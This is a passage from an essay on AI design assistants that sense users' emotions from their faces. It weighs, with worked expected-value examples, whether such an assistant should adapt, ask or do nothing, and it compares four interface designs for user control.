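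In a second experiment, 29 people brainstormed for three minutes about working from home. When their measured stress rose by 5%, the assistant offered sympathy and a concrete hint. When it fell, the assistant offered a light challenge. Participants felt this version was a better teammate than one that gave fixed encouragement, but their stress varied about as much with both. Some got new ideas from the hints, such as adding music. Others complained that words suddenly popped up while they were racing a countdown, and one said this caused extra stress.

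More recent projects have yet to show whether sensing improves creative work. *Introducing ReTiNA-Cinema* (2026) describes a proof-of-concept system that uses EEG to steer how an AI transforms a film while it plays. In *When Designers Sweat*, Cavallin and Spagnol (2026) recorded physiological signals from 16 professional designers as they used AI tools to develop an idea for a hand blender, but did not report those measurements.

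### The value of adapting and of asking

Suppose the assistant has seen the frown and has a change ready, such as dropping the current layout for a new direction. Let p be the chance that it has read her correctly and the change suits her. Let B be the gain from a fitting change and C the cost of an unwanted one. On average,

value of adapting = pB − (1 − p)C

Doing nothing is worth 0, so adapting is better only when p is greater than C/(B + C).

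With the invented values B = 1 and C = 3, adapting is worthwhile only if p is above 75%. C is larger because an unwanted change disrupts work that was going well. Its effects can also last, and *Partnering with Generative AI* (2025) cites research in which seeing AI content led to idea fixation, where people got stuck on what they had been shown. If p is 0.16, the chance that a scowl meant anger in the earlier example, adapting is worth 0.16 × 1 − 0.84 × 3 = −2.36.

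The assistant could also ask, "Do you want to try another direction?" Suppose the interruption reduces the value by 0.1, which is also an invented number. If she answers honestly, the assistant makes the change only when she wants it, so asking is worth 0.16 − 0.1 = 0.06. This is a small gain, but it beats the other options.

| Chance that the reading is right | Adapt | Ask | Do nothing | Best option |
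|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | −2.80 | −0.05 | 0 | Do nothing |
| 16% | −2.36 | 0.06 | 0 | Ask |
| 50% | −1.00 | 0.40 | 0 | Ask |
| 78% | 0.12 | 0.68 | 0 | Ask |
| 98% | 0.92 | 0.88 | 0 | Adapt |

With these values, asking is the best choice when p is between 10% and about 97%. Adapting without asking is better than doing nothing once p exceeds 75%, so a developer who compares only those two options will adapt too often.

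The 16% is the chance that she is angry at all, so it probably overstates the chance that a new direction would help. If her anger is about the unpaid invoice or a noisy neighbour half the time, that chance is at most 8%, and asking loses 0.02. The base rate behind the 16% may be about right, since people seem to enjoy designing. In Cascini's *From idea to creation* (2026), 83 participants described their experience from moment to moment while designing, and positive experiences dominated.

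The calculation also assumes that the tenth question is no more of a burden than the first. Suppose instead that the burden grows by 0.01 units with each question in a day, because she grows tired of them. The first six are still worth asking, the seventh brings no net gain, and by the thirteenth the losses have cancelled the earlier gains. If the assistant asked after all 225 of her daily scowls, it would lose about 239 units, compared with about 531 if it adapted after each one. An assistant should therefore ask only a few questions a day and save them for moments when the answer would change something important.

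A question is also most disruptive when the designer is concentrating, which is when many harmless scowls occur. If the disruption is 0.1 when she is angry and 0.3 when she is not, it averages 0.27 after a frown, and asking then produces a net loss of 0.11. Waiting for a pause would help. *Leveraging LLMs for Design Ideation* (2025) describes a brainstorming assistant that supplies analogies and prompts, and reports that speaking only under certain conditions made it less interruptive. A creative assistant can also ask "What would you change?" whenever it delivers a draft. The designer is going to reply anyway, so the question disrupts almost nothing, and the assistant doesn't need a camera to time it.

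*PIE-FRIDA* (Okogwu, 2024) presents a system that detects emotion in people's voices as they describe a picture they want to make with a painting robot. Its recogniser is trained on each user's own voice. When the emotion changes from one request to the next, the system assumes that the user is dissatisfied and asks whether they want a different image. Asking limits the damage if this assumption is wrong, which it often could be, since a change from bored to delighted would trigger the same question.

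### Arguments for adapting without being asked

Some people cannot or will not say how they feel, perhaps because they are too shy to criticise or too tired to explain what is wrong. Luo, Wang and Wang (2026), in *MindMirror*, argue that chatbots wrongly put the burden on the user, because a person who is blocked must formulate a clear request before getting help. In *Generative AI as a Mediator in Creator Collaboration* (2026), some creators imagined an AI that could notice stress or falling confidence and help them keep a good frame of mind.

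This is a good reason to build something, but face reading often works worst for the people it is meant to help. In the study by Keating and colleagues, people who found it hard to identify their own feelings made expressions that were harder to tell apart. Recognisers also misread people with facial paralysis. Signals the assistant already has can show that someone is stuck. Cavallin and Spagnol suggest interfaces that detect when a designer and an AI are going back and forth without progress. Four nearly identical requests in a row are better evidence of trouble than a lowered brow. The argument for face reading is stronger for a user who can neither type nor speak easily and who has chosen a face reader and trained it on their own expressions.

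Adapting silently also saves effort. *Introducing ReTiNA-Cinema* argues that repeatedly stopping to instruct an AI forces people to switch attention and breaks up their creative flow. But wrong guesses also break the flow, as Wei's participants found, so the argument is strongest where mistakes are easy to correct. If a film steered by brain activity turns bluer than the viewer likes, the next frames can adjust, whereas a lost layout may take an hour to rebuild.

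Abdellahi's project grew out of an earlier study of people drawing together, in which participants commented on each other's moves through speech and body language, and those who concentrated more on communicating were more satisfied with the collaboration. It would be strange to forbid an assistant to notice what any colleague would notice, but the people in that study were also talking, and they meant many of their signals for their partner. A good colleague who sees a frown usually asks "You don't like it?" before changing the drawing, so human practice supports asking at least as much as adapting.

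### Authorship and being taken at one's word

Cavallin and Spagnol note from research on professional practice that designers who use AI already worry about losing authorship. Sensing emotion from the face adds to this worry. Suppose the assistant keeps whatever makes the designer's face relax and drops whatever makes it tighten. After forty rounds, nothing in her poster bothers her, but she made none of the choices, and the assistant may have dropped a typeface she found ugly at first but would have come to like. An immediate reaction is only one part of taste, and artists often overrule it.

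The reply is that artists remain the authors of work shaped by outside influences. Editors cut novels, painters keep accidental drips, and musical instruments respond to movements the player hasn't consciously planned. The designer still decides whether to print the poster, and if she set up the system to follow her gut reactions, that was an artistic decision too. This seems right for a tool like ReTiNA-Cinema, where responding to the signal is the point. It doesn't cover an assistant that drops options without her knowing that her face caused it, because she can't overrule a choice she never saw. The answer therefore depends on whether she knows what her face controls and can easily take back control.

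If the designer says "I like it, carry on" while scowling, an assistant that changes course is trusting her face instead of taking her at her word. The instructions in the follow-up to *Empathic Prompting* required roughly this. They told the model to treat polite words with a negative expression as a sign that the user was filtering an emotion.

When the designer says "carry on", she is giving an instruction as well as reporting how she feels. She can be wrong about whether she is annoyed and still have the authority to decide that the work should continue. People regularly go on with things that annoy them, often for good reasons. A defender can point out that people do say "fine" when they aren't, and that friends are sometimes right not to believe them, but a friend who doubts "I'm fine" normally asks once more and then lets it go.

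The evidence also favours trusting her words over her face. In the study with the humanoid robot, words matched people's own reports more often than faces did, and Affectiva's software missed more than half of the turns that Abdellahi's participants had enjoyed. A sensible rule would be for the assistant to ask at most one question when face and words conflict, then rely on the answer for the rest of the task.

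### Four designs compared

Developers can give the designer more or less control over emotion sensing. In the table's examples, she has just frowned at a long critique of her poster.

| Design | What happens after the frown | If the guess is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Explicit controls | Nothing, until she presses "shorter", "blunter" or "new direction" | There is no guess |
| Visible estimate | A small label reads "Stuck?", and she can confirm, change or ignore it | She corrects the label, or starts to believe it |
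| Sensing on request | Nothing, unless she has asked the assistant to watch her reaction | She ignores the result |
| Change that is easy to undo | The critique folds up into two lines, with a "show everything" button | She clicks once, if she notices |

Explicit controls can also let people express feelings. *Orchid* (2025) describes a creative tool with a "me" page where people enter their emotional state and design preferences, and participants in its evaluation found this useful. In *One Kiss*, Wang, Jiang and Lyu (2026) let people steer AI-generated comics with emojis that set how the story should feel. Only six people tried it, but the idea suits creative work well, because an assistant often needs to know the intended mood of the piece more than the mood of its maker, who may be cheerful while drawing a sad comic.

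Explicit controls have a drawback, which is that people have to use them. A designer who enters "tired" at nine in the morning may be wide awake by noon but have forgotten the setting, and not understand why the assistant's replies are so brief. Settings that expire after an hour would easily fix this.

MindMirror takes a picture when the user starts a check and shows an emotion label that the user can confirm, change or ignore. The user then answers three questions about the obstacle, what they have tried and their next goal, and a language model on their own computer suggests three steps. The answers are probably more useful than the label because they contain the information the model needs to help. Six digital workers tried the prototype, and the results suggest they valued being able to correct the label.

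MindMirror lets the designer correct the camera's guess about their state, but its prompt includes both the original guess and the state the designer confirmed. If the designer changes "angry" to "concentrating", the model still receives "angry" a line earlier and may soften its suggestions anyway. The program should leave the rejected guess out of the prompt.

Showing an estimate can also change what people say they feel. In Wei's pilot sessions, users who saw their emotion scores tended to revise their view of their own emotions, so Wei hid the scores in the main experiments. A designer who reads "Stuck?" may likewise decide that she is stuck. Wei recommends hiding the raw scores while giving a brief reason for what the assistant did. This is a reasonable compromise, though "I shortened this because you seemed tired" still reveals the estimate. "I shortened this. Do you want the full version?"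 avoids the suggestion but leaves out the reason, so the assistant would have to give the reason in its settings and when the designer asks.

Sensing on request makes a reading more likely to be informative. Suppose the designer has eight drafts and wants to record her first reaction to each. She presses a button, and the assistant shows the drafts one at a time for five seconds, much as Wei's program did with its images. Her expression then is more likely to concern the draft than a frown at a random moment, so p rises. Starting the sensing herself also settles most of the question of consent. But she may pose for a camera she has just switched on, and sorting the drafts into two piles would probably take less time and give a better answer. A developer would have a reason to keep the feature only if it worked better than sorting.

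Making changes easy to undo reduces C. If the designer can undo an unwanted change with one click, so that C is only 0.1, adapting is worthwhile whenever p is above 9%. At 16%, the expected gain is 0.08, slightly more than from asking. This is the strongest argument for acting on a weak signal, and it doesn't require a better camera or model.

This depends on her noticing the change, though. If she misses half of the unwanted changes, and each of those counts as the full loss of 3, the average loss is 1.55 and the threshold rises to 61%. She can see a folded critique with a visible button, or a new layout beside the old one, but she can't notice a criticism that the assistant left out because she looked discouraged, since nothing on the screen shows that it is missing. If the assistant folds the critique, the two lines that remain must include the warning about the unreadable date.
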